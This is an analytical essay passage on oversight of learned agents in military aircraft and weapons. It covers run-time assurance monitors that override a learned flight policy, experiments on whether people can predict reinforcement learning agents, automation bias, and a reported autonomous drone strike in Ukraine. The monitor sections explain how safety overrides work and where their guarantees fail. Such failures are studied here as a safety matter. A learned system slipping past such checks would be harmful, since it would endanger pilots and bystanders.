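Run-time assurance is a separate, simpler monitor that overrides a controller that is about to exceed set safety limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It would have done the same with a neural network at the controls, because it monitors the aircraft's path and works without an explanation of how the aircraft got there.

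An altitude floor shows how this works. Suppose the floor is 5,000 feet and the backup manoeuvre is a pull-up. It takes half a second to start and then slows the descent by 100 feet per second every second, roughly a 4 g pull. For an aircraft at height h, falling at v feet per second, the lowest point of the recovery will be

h_low = h − 0.5v − v²/200.

The learned policy puts the aircraft into a dive, descending at 600 feet per second. At 8,000 feet, the monitor calculates that a recovery would use 300 feet during the delay and 1,800 during the pull-up, so the aircraft would bottom out at 5,900 feet. This is above the 5,000-foot floor, so the monitor passes on the policy's command unchanged. One second later, the aircraft is at 7,400 feet and would bottom out at 5,300, so the policy keeps control. At 7,100 feet, the aircraft would bottom out at exactly 5,000, so the monitor must discard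 the policy's command and start the pull-up by then. (A real monitor acts slightly earlier because it checks at intervals.) The policy gets control back when the aircraft is safely out of the dive.

In a shallower dive at 300 feet per second, recovery needs only 600 feet, so the monitor would not step in until the aircraft reached 5,600 feet. In the steep dive, that would be much too late, because the aircraft would still be above the floor but could no longer avoid dropping below it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the limit now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying it.

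This calculation does not use the policy, so if the model of the aircraft is right and the backup works, the aircraft stays above the floor whatever the policy commands. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy every night without verifying the monitor again. The X-62A's "safety trip" system seems to work similarly. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said it let the team update agents and fly them again within hours without airworthiness problems.

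An abrupt override can spoil a manoeuvre that was nearly safe, so some monitors take over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βs).

Here s is the margin of safety left and β sets how late the monitor steps in. If s is the spare height in feet and β is 0.005, the pilot has 99 per cent of control with 900 feet to spare, 78 per cent with 300 feet, 39 per cent with 100 feet and none at the limit.

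They tested their system on the X-62A in September 2024, at fourteen test points over five flights. In one test they set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700, and asked the pilot to try to fly through both. The aircraft stayed between them. In another they limited the load to between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. In their simplified model of the aircraft the load could not overshoot these limits, but in flight it did, by fractions of a g. The overshoot did no harm, but it illustrates a warning from Hobbs and colleagues that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model.

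In these flights, the monitor supervised a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a similar monitor over a network trained by reinforcement learning, but on a simulated X-62A. The same mathematics applies to both, but a learned policy might spend far more time close to the limits than a person would, and errors in the model matter most there.

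### Freedom inside the limits

If the aircraft is at 12,000 feet, well above the 5,000-foot floor, and an opponent approaches from ahead, the policy may break left, break right, climb, or continue straight for a head-on shot. The monitor will allow any of these because they all leave plenty of room to recover. A human wingman half a mile to the left badly needs to know which maneuver the aircraft will make, and knowing the floor doesn't help him predict it.

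The engineers could add another limit, such as a minimum distance of 1,000 feet from any friendly aircraft. This would protect the wingman from a collision, but he still could not plan his turn around a manoeuvre he could not foresee. They could keep adding limits until only one manoeuvre was left, but then there would be no point in training a policy.

The monitor can also make the aircraft harder to follow. A wingman who has learned to expect a dive must also know the height at which the pull-up will interrupt it, which changes with speed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) distinguishes monitors that make small corrections, monitors that switch briefly to a planned manoeuvre, and "latched" monitors that keep control until certain conditions are met. Latching interrupts the mission more, but a person flying alongside would probably find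 it easier to follow because control switches less often.

Responsibility divides in the same way. If the aircraft drops below the altitude floor, an inquiry can question whoever chose the floor and whoever approved the model of the aircraft, as with Patriot's written criteria. If the aircraft stays above the floor but turns into its wingman, the monitor has worked as designed, and the inquiry would have to examine the reward, the training fights and the decision to put a person next to that policy.

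### Pilots' trust

ACE aimed to increase trust, which is hard to measure. Aviation Today reported that Daniel Javorsek of the US Air Force said in 2020 that the purpose of the trials was to increase trust in AI, regardless of who won the final dogfight. Kohler's announcement of the flight results includes no trust score. The closest thing to one is the report that safety pilots did not use the switch during the dogfights.

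A safety pilot's decision to leave the switch alone is some evidence that he trusts the agent, but he may also do so because he trusts the safety trip system, or because he has read the test plan and knows what is about to happen. Kendall's willingness to fly likewise shows little about whether he could have predicted the aircraft's next turn, because he was trusting the large test organisation behind it as well as the learned agent.

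Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, examine how trust forms, lasts or declines during autonomous flights, although their aircraft was not a fighter. They object that many models treat trust as static. One model they apply divides the grounds for trust into process (how the system works), performance (how well it works) and purpose (what it is for). Uneventful flights can make a pilot more confident in the system's performance without teaching the pilot how it works.

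A simple test could measure a pilot's trust in the agent separately from his ability to predict it. Before each pass, the pilot in the back seat would say which way he expects the agent to break and rate his trust in it from 1 to 7. If he rates it 6 but gets the direction right only 55 per cent of the time, he may well be right to trust it not to crash, but he should not plan his own manoeuvres around what he expects it to do.

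### The Gripen E and uncrewed combat aircraft

In 2025 a learned agent flew a type of fighter that is in service with air forces. Helsing (2025), a European defence company, announced that its agent Centaur had flown a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic on 28 May and 3 June, under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency. Centaur had also learned through self-play, and Helsing says it went through decades of virtual combat every 24 hours. The task was combat beyond visual range, which has gradually become the main kind of air combat. Pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see, and manoeuvre to break an enemy's radar lock or make an incoming missile use up its energy.

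Reports differ on how much Centaur controlled. Helsing says that Centaur had control of the Gripen, with a safety pilot able to take it back at any time, and Saab (2025) says the same of all three flights. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two took place in a simulator and that in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. The companies have first-hand knowledge of the flights, but they also have a commercial interest in the aircraft and the agent. If Shephard is right about the third flight, Centaur was advising a pilot, who could have refused any turn before making it.

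The accounts agree more closely about firing. Centaur cued the pilot to shoot, and the pilot made the decision. This formally keeps a person responsible for the shot, but the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado also made its own decision. A pilot cued to fire from a position the agent chose may have only seconds to work out why the agent is recommending the shot. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur but publishes no results that would let an outsider check the claim, and it does not report in its announcement how well the pilots could anticipate the agent.

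The US Air Force wants to use such software on a much larger scale. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refers to plans for more than a thousand collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, and argues that testing on the X-62A would take too much money and time for a fleet of that size. It proposes a faster simulated environment for testing what agents can and cannot do. In newer work, one team trained a different kind of network to fly the X-62A within six months, while training for ACE could take years. The Air Force also plans to equip ordinary F-16s as test aircraft.

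Faster training helps the engineers more than it helps the pilots who will fly alongside the learned agents. If a supplier can produce a new agent in a day, a squadron might have to get used to a different policy every week. The Air Force is also getting the autonomy software for its uncrewed jets from different companies than the ones supplying the airframes, which complicates liability if a jet crashes. The pilot of the crewed fighter would be flying beside a jet with no safety pilot on board to switch the software off.

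## Experiments on whether people can understand and predict learned agents

Pilots' trust in the X-62A is weak evidence of whether they could have predicted its next turn. Other researchers have tested prediction directly, mostly with students and simple games. They pause the game, ask people what the agent will do next, and compare the answers with what it does. They may also ask people to describe how the agent works. Giving people an explanation of the agent that improves their descriptions does not always improve their predictions.

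### Describing and predicting a game-playing agent

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 124 students at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. The students watched a trained agent play a simple war game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of the map's four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. After 30,000 practice games, its neural networks could estimate the future points from each possible attack, and it chose the attack with the highest estimate.

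The students fell into four groups. A control group saw only the map, the agent's moves and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars, which break each estimate down by the source of the points, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The fourth group saw both.

At each decision point, the students predicted the attack before they saw what the agent did and any explanation their group received. The only explanations they could use for each prediction were therefore those of earlier moves.

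At the end, each student described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 200 such experiments). Across all groups, students who had seen reward bars also scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

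The predictions did not follow this pattern. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At four of the decision points, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, none of the four groups did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At the fourth decision, for example, 77 per cent of the students were wrong. They expected the agent to attack an enemy tank because it was weak or threatened an ally, but the agent attacked elsewhere.

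At three other decisions, the students with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control student got the sixth move right by picking the enemy with the lowest health, while some students with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Everyone had at least eight minutes per decision, whereas a safety pilot watching a head-on pass has about a second.

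People sometimes improve with practice. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants worked with saliency maps of a Pacman-playing agent, and their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. They were still wrong more than a third of the time, even though the game has few possible moves.

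### How each kind of explanation can mislead

To make a saliency map, a program changes one part of the input and measures how much the output changes. Anderson and colleagues' program removed a tank from the agent's input, for instance, or turned a friend into an enemy, or altered an object's health by 30 per cent. The brightness of part i is roughly

saliency_i = |Q(s, a) − Q(s_i, a)|,

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future score for action a in situation s, and s_i is the same situation with part i changed.

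Suppose the trained boat from the earlier example has an estimate of 8 for turning left. Removing the kayak from the input lowers the estimate to 3, so the kayak gets a brightness of 5 on the map. This shows that the kayak matters to the estimate, but a boat that had learned to steer towards kayaks could produce the same bright spot. If there are two kayaks ahead and either is enough to make the boat turn, removing only one leaves the estimate at 8. Both kayaks therefore stay dark, even though together they are the whole reason for the turn.

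Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes a real case from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A program marked the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky", and then the parts that counted as evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps were very similar, but someone who saw only the husky map might have found it convincing.

Reward bars rely on a simple sum. If c stands for a type of reward, then

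Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

Suppose attacking a fort has an estimate of +70 for damage to the enemy and −30 for damage to allies, a total of 40, while attacking a tank has +50 and −25, a total of 25. The agent attacks the fort, and the reward bars show the trade-off behind that choice. But each bar is a forecast and can be wrong. Anderson and colleagues' agent often predicted heavy penalties for hurting allies even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes attacked at random, allies included, and its estimates still included the penalties for hitting allies after the random attacks had stopped. Eight students noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars, which counts in the bars' favour. However, a less careful reader could have concluded that the agent was about to attack its own side.

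The bars also show only what the designers included in the reward. The boat's reward did not penalise near misses, so its display would have no bar for them.

Example cases avoid some of these problems because they show what the agent did. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people search an agent's behaviour by specifying how a sequence starts, how it ends and what must hold in between. Some participants struggled with the constraints. The selection of examples can also mislead. Twenty clips of clean passes round a trawler do not show how the agent behaves in fog, and the person choosing the clips may prefer the clean passes.

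*Can you see how I learn?* (2025) asked observers what they inferred about agents as the agents learned, and warns that the goals users project onto an agent may not match its real ones. For example, the boat may pass behind trawlers because that route is usually shorter. A crew that has seen it do this ten times may decide that it is being courteous, but it will cut in front of the eleventh trawler if that route is shorter.

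A written explanation can describe a simplified copy of the agent rather than the agent itself. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, to imitate agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The tree for one agent's search behaviour was about 83 per cent accurate, so an explanation based on it starts from the wrong action about one time in six, however fluent the text is.

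A classifier's stated confidence can be accurate overall but misleading in particular conditions, even though it seems the simplest help for an operator with little time. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 objects, each with 90 per cent confidence, and gets 900 right. If 50 of those objects appeared in fog and it got only 20 of them right, its accuracy in fog was 40 per cent, but the display still showed 90 per cent. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest that analysts break accuracy down by subgroup and compare the training data with the data expected in operation. They add that methods for quantifying uncertainty exist but are routinely absent from AI systems.

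### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

DARPA did much to raise the profile of research on explainable AI. According to Wood, the field aims first to make models easier to explain without much loss of performance, and second to enable people to understand them, trust them appropriately and manage them. Only tests on people can show whether an explanation achieves the second aim.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) reports that researchers often skip such tests or simply ask participants how well they understood. The answers measure users' opinions, which the paper argues cannot establish whether an explanation works for its purpose. For example, ASQ-IT's users rated it as significantly effective in three of four categories. Such ratings are useful for evaluating an interface, but a person can like an explanation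 and still mispredict the agent.

Gyevnar and Towers prefer tests that ask people to predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. Each test has drawbacks. The next action may be easy to guess, and an agent that takes thousands of small steps may follow a plan that no single step reveals. The explanation given to participants also must not reveal the answer, which rules out some that an operator would find very useful, such as "turning left now".

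Some experiments measure both people's opinions of explanations and how well they understand or predict the agent. The search-and-rescue study asked participants whether an explanation was reasonable and helpful, and what the agent would do next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to groups with or without explanations. It aimed to measure how accurately they identified the causes of an agent's failures, and to measure their satisfaction and trust separately.

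*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest of these experiments to a military task, a simulated surveillance mission. The participants were 60 university students and staff, nearly all of whom regularly played video games. Each flew one aircraft while an agent flew another. Together they had to identify targets and then fly closer, at the risk of damage, to identify the targets' weapons. The agent followed written rules, so the experiment shows how well people predict a machine that is in principle easy to explain.

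A third of the participants first read a six-page document (a model card) on how the agent planned its path and chose targets, and what it did well and badly. Another third flew a practice round with it. The rest learned only what it was for and how to command it. After four rounds of four minutes each, everyone took a three-question quiz on what the agent would do in a given situation.

The readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, the practice group 1.84 and the control group 1.50. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). If every question had two possible answers, as the published example does, guessing would also average 1.50. The control group had spent 16 minutes flying with the agent before the quiz, which may have narrowed the gap, but the group had learned little that the quiz measured.

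One question was whether the agent would prioritise a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others. It would not, because its rule required at least seven more, but only 45 per cent of the readers got this right. Most participants considered the formulas behind the agent's priorities too complex to use during the game, and Patriot's written criteria were no more useful to its crews in 2003.

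The readers described the agent's internal processes better than the practice group, who also reported understanding them less well, but the two groups scored almost the same on the quiz. AI experience did not help either. Among those who had read the card or practised, people with AI experience averaged 1.45 and people without it 2.11. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the experienced participants applied assumptions from other systems. The subgroups are small, so this is only weak evidence that general AI courses may not solve the problem.

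The card and the practice round changed what participants did. The agent's aircraft could take more damage than the human's, and participants who knew this were quicker to send it after the weapons. Average scores still hardly differed, at 1,287 points for those who read the card, 1,295 for the practice group and 1,275 for the control group. Many of those who read the card settled on a cautious plan that left all the risk to the agent, which kept them from the highest scores.

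### Following advice that may be wrong

Operators sometimes have to decide whether to accept a machine's advice rather than predict its behaviour. They can err through automation bias or through algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good. Horowitz and Kahn examined both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment in nine countries on national security decisions. They cite the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado shootdown among their sources.

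*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares respondents from the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Respondents decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then receive a recommendation and may change their answer. The recommendation comes from an AI or a human analyst, has high or low confidence, and is right or wrong, which makes eight conditions. In a ninth condition, respondents learn that their team cannot reach them, and their first answer stands.

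The design needs wrong recommendations because, if the advice were always right, a respondent who copied it blindly would get a perfect score and look like an excellent judge. The human analyst provides a baseline for how often people defer to advice. Suppose that 100 people first identify an aircraft correctly and then receive wrong advice. If 30 switch when the advice comes from an AI and 20 switch when it comes from an analyst described as equally reliable, then 20 of the 30 switches may reflect ordinary deference to advice, and only the other ten are evidence of extra deference to the machine.

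Comparing the Academy with the public also tests whether findings from civilian surveys carry over to people training to be officers. It cannot establish how an experienced crew would behave under attack, because survey respondents are in no danger and, unlike the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado, can see the aircraft's wings and tail.

### The ResQu model

The value of an operator's own information is central to a mathematical model by Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They wanted to measure how much of an outcome comes from the human when a person and a machine decide together. The model uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a variable X with possible values x,

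H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y. If Z is the system's final action and Y stands for everything the machine has sensed, worked out and selected, the human's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility is 0 if the machine's part completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the machine. In their main example, an automated weapon classifies an object as a target or not (Y), and a human makes the final choice to attack or hold fire (X). The measure is then H(X|Y) / H(X), where H is entropy.

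Suppose the machine recommends "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the operator follows it in 95 per cent of cases of each kind. Overall, the operator also says yes half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 95 per cent chance of one answer and a 5 per cent chance of the other:

H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29. With the same full formal authority over every shot, an operator who followed the machine 80 per cent of the time would have a share of 0.72, and one who followed it 99 per cent of the time would have a share of 0.08.

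Douer and Meyer then calculated what a perfectly rational operator would do. They assign the machine and the human each a sensitivity, which measures how well each can tell targets from non-targets. In their example, one object in five is a target, and the human and machine work from independent evidence. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human's share falls below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The rational operator defers because the machine is usually better informed. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile" and can expose operators to blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

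They also find that it may make no difference whether the human must approve an attack or must intervene to stop it, because the same person gets the same information either way. But the model leaves out time and assumes that the operator knows how the machine works. The director whose order led to the F/A-18's loss either did not know or had forgotten what automatic mode would do.

The share does not measure good judgement. Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, divided evenly between yes and no. The first overrides exactly those 50, so all 1,000 decisions are right. The second overrides 50 at random, correcting two or three errors but spoiling about 47 good recommendations, which leaves about 95 wrong decisions. Both operators have a share of 0.29. A third operator who checks every recommendation carefully and finds them all correct has a share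 of 0, as does one who accepts them all without checking.

Douer and Meyer say their model measures causal responsibility averaged over many future events, which differs from moral or legal responsibility for a single event. The model is most useful to designers. If a proposed display leaves the operator with a 0.05 share of causal responsibility, designers should ask what independent information the operator has and whether anyone could fairly blame the operator for the result.

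### Whether operators need explanations

Wood thinks explanations are mostly for engineers. Many autonomous weapons in service, such as missiles that home in on radar, contain little or no AI, and a soldier who knows when they work and when they fail knows enough to use them. When a system is opaque, he argues, explanations help the people who design it and those who investigate its mistakes, but rarely the people who use it. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. An advance list of everything that might affect its choices would be either incomplete or too long to use.

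If a human supervises the weapon, Wood expects a short explanation to leave out the subtle factor that matters and a long one to take too much time. He also worries that explanations will make commanders careless. They may assume that anyone with general training can run any explainable system, and treat explainability as a "check box" for responsible use.

Wood would rather have handlers who train with one system for a long time, as soldiers do with combat dogs. A good handler can't read a dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six ways his own dog sniffs, and he doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, likewise expect people to predict a system's responses better as they become familiar with it.

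One weakness of the analogy with dogs is that retraining can change an agent abruptly, and the engineers on the X-62A retrained its agents daily. Wood excludes systems that keep learning in service, but ordinary software releases raise much the same problem. The experiments also give his view only modest support. Practice raised quiz scores no more than the model card did, and Anderson and colleagues' students did not improve at all. However, these results do not refute him, because neither experiment gave people anything like the months that a dog handler gets.

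He also cites DARPA's dogfighting agents as a case where opacity is harmless, since fighters in air combat are unlikely to attack the wrong thing. He may be right about targeting, but an aircraft that identifies every target correctly can still kill a wingman in a collision.

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, worry more about the organisation that buys the system. Both work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry. They write that companies either do not make their methods transparent or keep them secret for fear of losing an advantage, so armed forces cannot check what they have bought. They propose that suppliers keep their systems closed to the market but open them to audits by trusted governments under strict contracts. They also want armed forces to build up their own experts, a recommendation that would benefit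 centres like theirs.

Some planning software assumes that a small change in conditions produces a small change in results, but in war, conditions can change abruptly. An operator could use the software for months in calm conditions without seeing any sign of this assumption. An auditor who found it could test the software on sudden changes and warn the operator about them.

Wood could accept most of this, because auditors are closer to his engineers than to his handlers. The remaining disagreement is about what should reach the operator. Larwood and colleagues, who work for a systems engineering consultancy, draw on earlier research to say that operators should have access to a system's intent, function, status, capabilities and limitations. They do not require an account of the network's weights. They also say that operators who cannot understand a system's advice may start ignoring the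 system or follow it anyway, both failures that a designer can anticipate.

Bowers and colleagues' interviews partly support this emphasis on function and limits. Thirteen participants said it helped to know the agent's strengths and weaknesses, and this knowledge led people to give it the dangerous work. But 23 said it helped to know how the agent planned its path and chose its targets, because they could then anticipate what it would do. So people did want to know something about how the agent worked, but they wanted a rule of thumb such as "it goes to the nearest target" and had little use for the formulas.

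A useful card for the trained boat might say that it stops in fog, can miss wooden dinghies on radar, and passes within a metre of kayaks. A sailor can act on these facts without knowing what a neural network is. Someone who understands neural networks would have to find the facts first, and check them again whenever the manufacturer releases a new policy.

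## The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that nobody had been steering the drone and that a trained model on board had selected its final target. If the newspaper is right, the crew that launched the drone could not watch it act, unlike participants in the experiments on prediction, who could watch the agent between guesses.

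The newspaper relied on Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons for thinking the drone was autonomous. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident. Accounts of the Russian side are therefore inferred from debris and from how the drones flew.

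### From launch to explosion

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive for 30 to 60 kilometres, depending on the version, according to Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. This one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

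Ukrainian specialists believe that the flight had two stages. An operator first programmed the drone to fly to this particular petrol station. The onboard computer held images of the terrain, which it could match against the camera's view to keep the drone on course. Near the station, a model trained to recognise certain kinds of object took over the aiming and probably selected propane tanks.

People therefore chose the place, and the model selected the aim point within it. The code also specified which kinds of object to attack. Anyone who can read code can check that part, but they can't tell from it which shapes and shadows the model will label a propane tank. Zaporizhzhia's defenders are trying to exploit this by deliberately creating a distribution shift. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, they have propped plastic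 sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt the image recognition. This may well work, but the defenders cannot know what a drone will hit if it fails to find a tank, and the Russian crews probably cannot either.

On 6 July the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall before reaching a tank and exploded near people sheltering below, Tom's Hardware reports. The regional administration's first count that night was two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026).

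So the deaths seem to have resulted from an error in the drone's flight. The published accounts do not make clear whether the trained model contributed to this error. If the model had already selected a tank behind the apartment building and turned the drone towards it, that selection led the drone into the wall. If the drone was still on its programmed course, whoever drew the course sent it into the building, and the model had no part in the deaths.

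### What the wreckage shows

The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could steer the drones after launch. They are weaker evidence that the drones selected their own targets, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates and explodes there doesn't need such an antenna either.

The evidence for self-targeting comes from the drones' computers. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that sell for a few hundred dollars and that developers use for robotics and image recognition. Nvidia confirmed the identification from the newspaper's photographs. The modules were not encrypted, so the investigators could view the stored terrain images and read the code that specified the target types. The images and code show what the makers had prepared the drones to do. Only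 a record of the flight could show whether the model had selected anything before the drone hit the wall, and none of the accounts mentions one.

It is also uncertain which drone the readable module came from. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials said it was the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, but that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones. The Insider writes of modules from the wreckage of other drones, while Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The module's source matters because equipment varies between Molniya drones, so code from one may not show how another works. Another autonomous Molniya that the Ukrainians recovered carried a different board, the FlyCore FC-202, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc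 drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*.

Some of the evidence predates the deaths, which makes it less likely that Ukrainian officials made up the account afterwards. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya drone with only a camera and a computer had hit a Ukrainian site. He then warned that Russia was using such drones on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer gave protection.

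Reuters could not independently verify the reports, according to IRTAFAX's *ООН закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні*. Senior UN and Red Cross officials declined to comment on 25 August, and The Guardian reported one death rather than three, according to Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said on 7 September that he was "horrified by reports" of the strike, as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*. He was reacting to press reports and did not claim to have confirmed them. The drone's makers had probably equipped it to select its own target, but it is less certain that it had done so when it crashed.

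### What the launch crew could have known

Nobody outside Russia knows who launched the drone or what their superiors had told them. The crew may have studied test results, or they may have had only a page of launch instructions. They may not even have known that the drone selected its own aim point, since a soldier can launch a Molniya while believing that it flies to fixed coordinates.

The planners sent a bomb to a petrol station in a large city, and they did not need a trained model to suggest that target. Russia destroyed 37 petrol stations belonging to Ukraine's Naftogaz Group in the first seven months of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian strike on Ukrnafta petrol station in Dnipropetrovsk region kills two adults* (2026). If somebody loaded images of the approach into the drone, those images presumably included the apartment building, although a picture taken from above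 may not show how tall a building is.

The planners must also have known that the weapon was new. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Russia had already spent months on self-targeting trials with another drone, the V2U, which Beskrestnov believes it uses to train its neural network. An army runs trials because it does not yet know how a weapon will behave, and Russia ran the Zaporizhzhia trials over an inhabited city.

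The crew would have learned little from the launches. A crew without a video link does not see what its drone does after the first few minutes, whereas Wood's dog handlers get to know a dog by watching it for months. The crew may have learned about the wall from the Ukrainian news, if at all.

### The Ukrainian test

Ukraine had reportedly used self-targeting drones against people in a test two years earlier. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made the claim public on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, and treats it as unconfirmed.

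The account of the strike comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to the summary of his account in Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a unit launched ten quadcopters in "Terminator" mode, which flew to a set area and searched it for targets with no video and no link to the people who had launched them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

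This is a confident prediction about an area, and it does not require predicting what a single drone will do. But Kokhanovskyy said the piloted drones that flew over afterwards found a couple of soldiers and one truck. If each hit took one drone, seven of the ten are unaccounted for, though several may have hit the truck. Nobody has published footage of the attacks. Inspecting bodies from the air also cannot establish whether one of the soldiers was already wounded or trying to surrender, in which case the law protected him. The word "everything" includes soldiers in that position and any residents who had stayed behind.

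The Russian and Ukrainian crews both gave up control of their drones at launch and did not know what each one would do next. The Ukrainians, if the story is true, sent theirs to a stretch of front where they could expect to find mostly enemy soldiers. Not knowing was far more dangerous to civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

According to Channel 24, the test was not repeated because Ukraine's rules require a person to make the final decision to strike. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that his unit's drones can lock on to a target and fly the last metres by themselves, but that a person is always involved. But Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said that Ukraine had lately tested a system that selects its own targets, using it against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The rules therefore either have exceptions or have changed.

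### The arguments of Matthias and Sparrow

Philosophers had described the problem of blame for such machines long before anyone built this one. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, wrote about learning machines in general, and his examples include a lift and a robot pet. His argument has four steps:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
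2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can, even in principle, predict all of it.
3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the things it does.
4. For those things, we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

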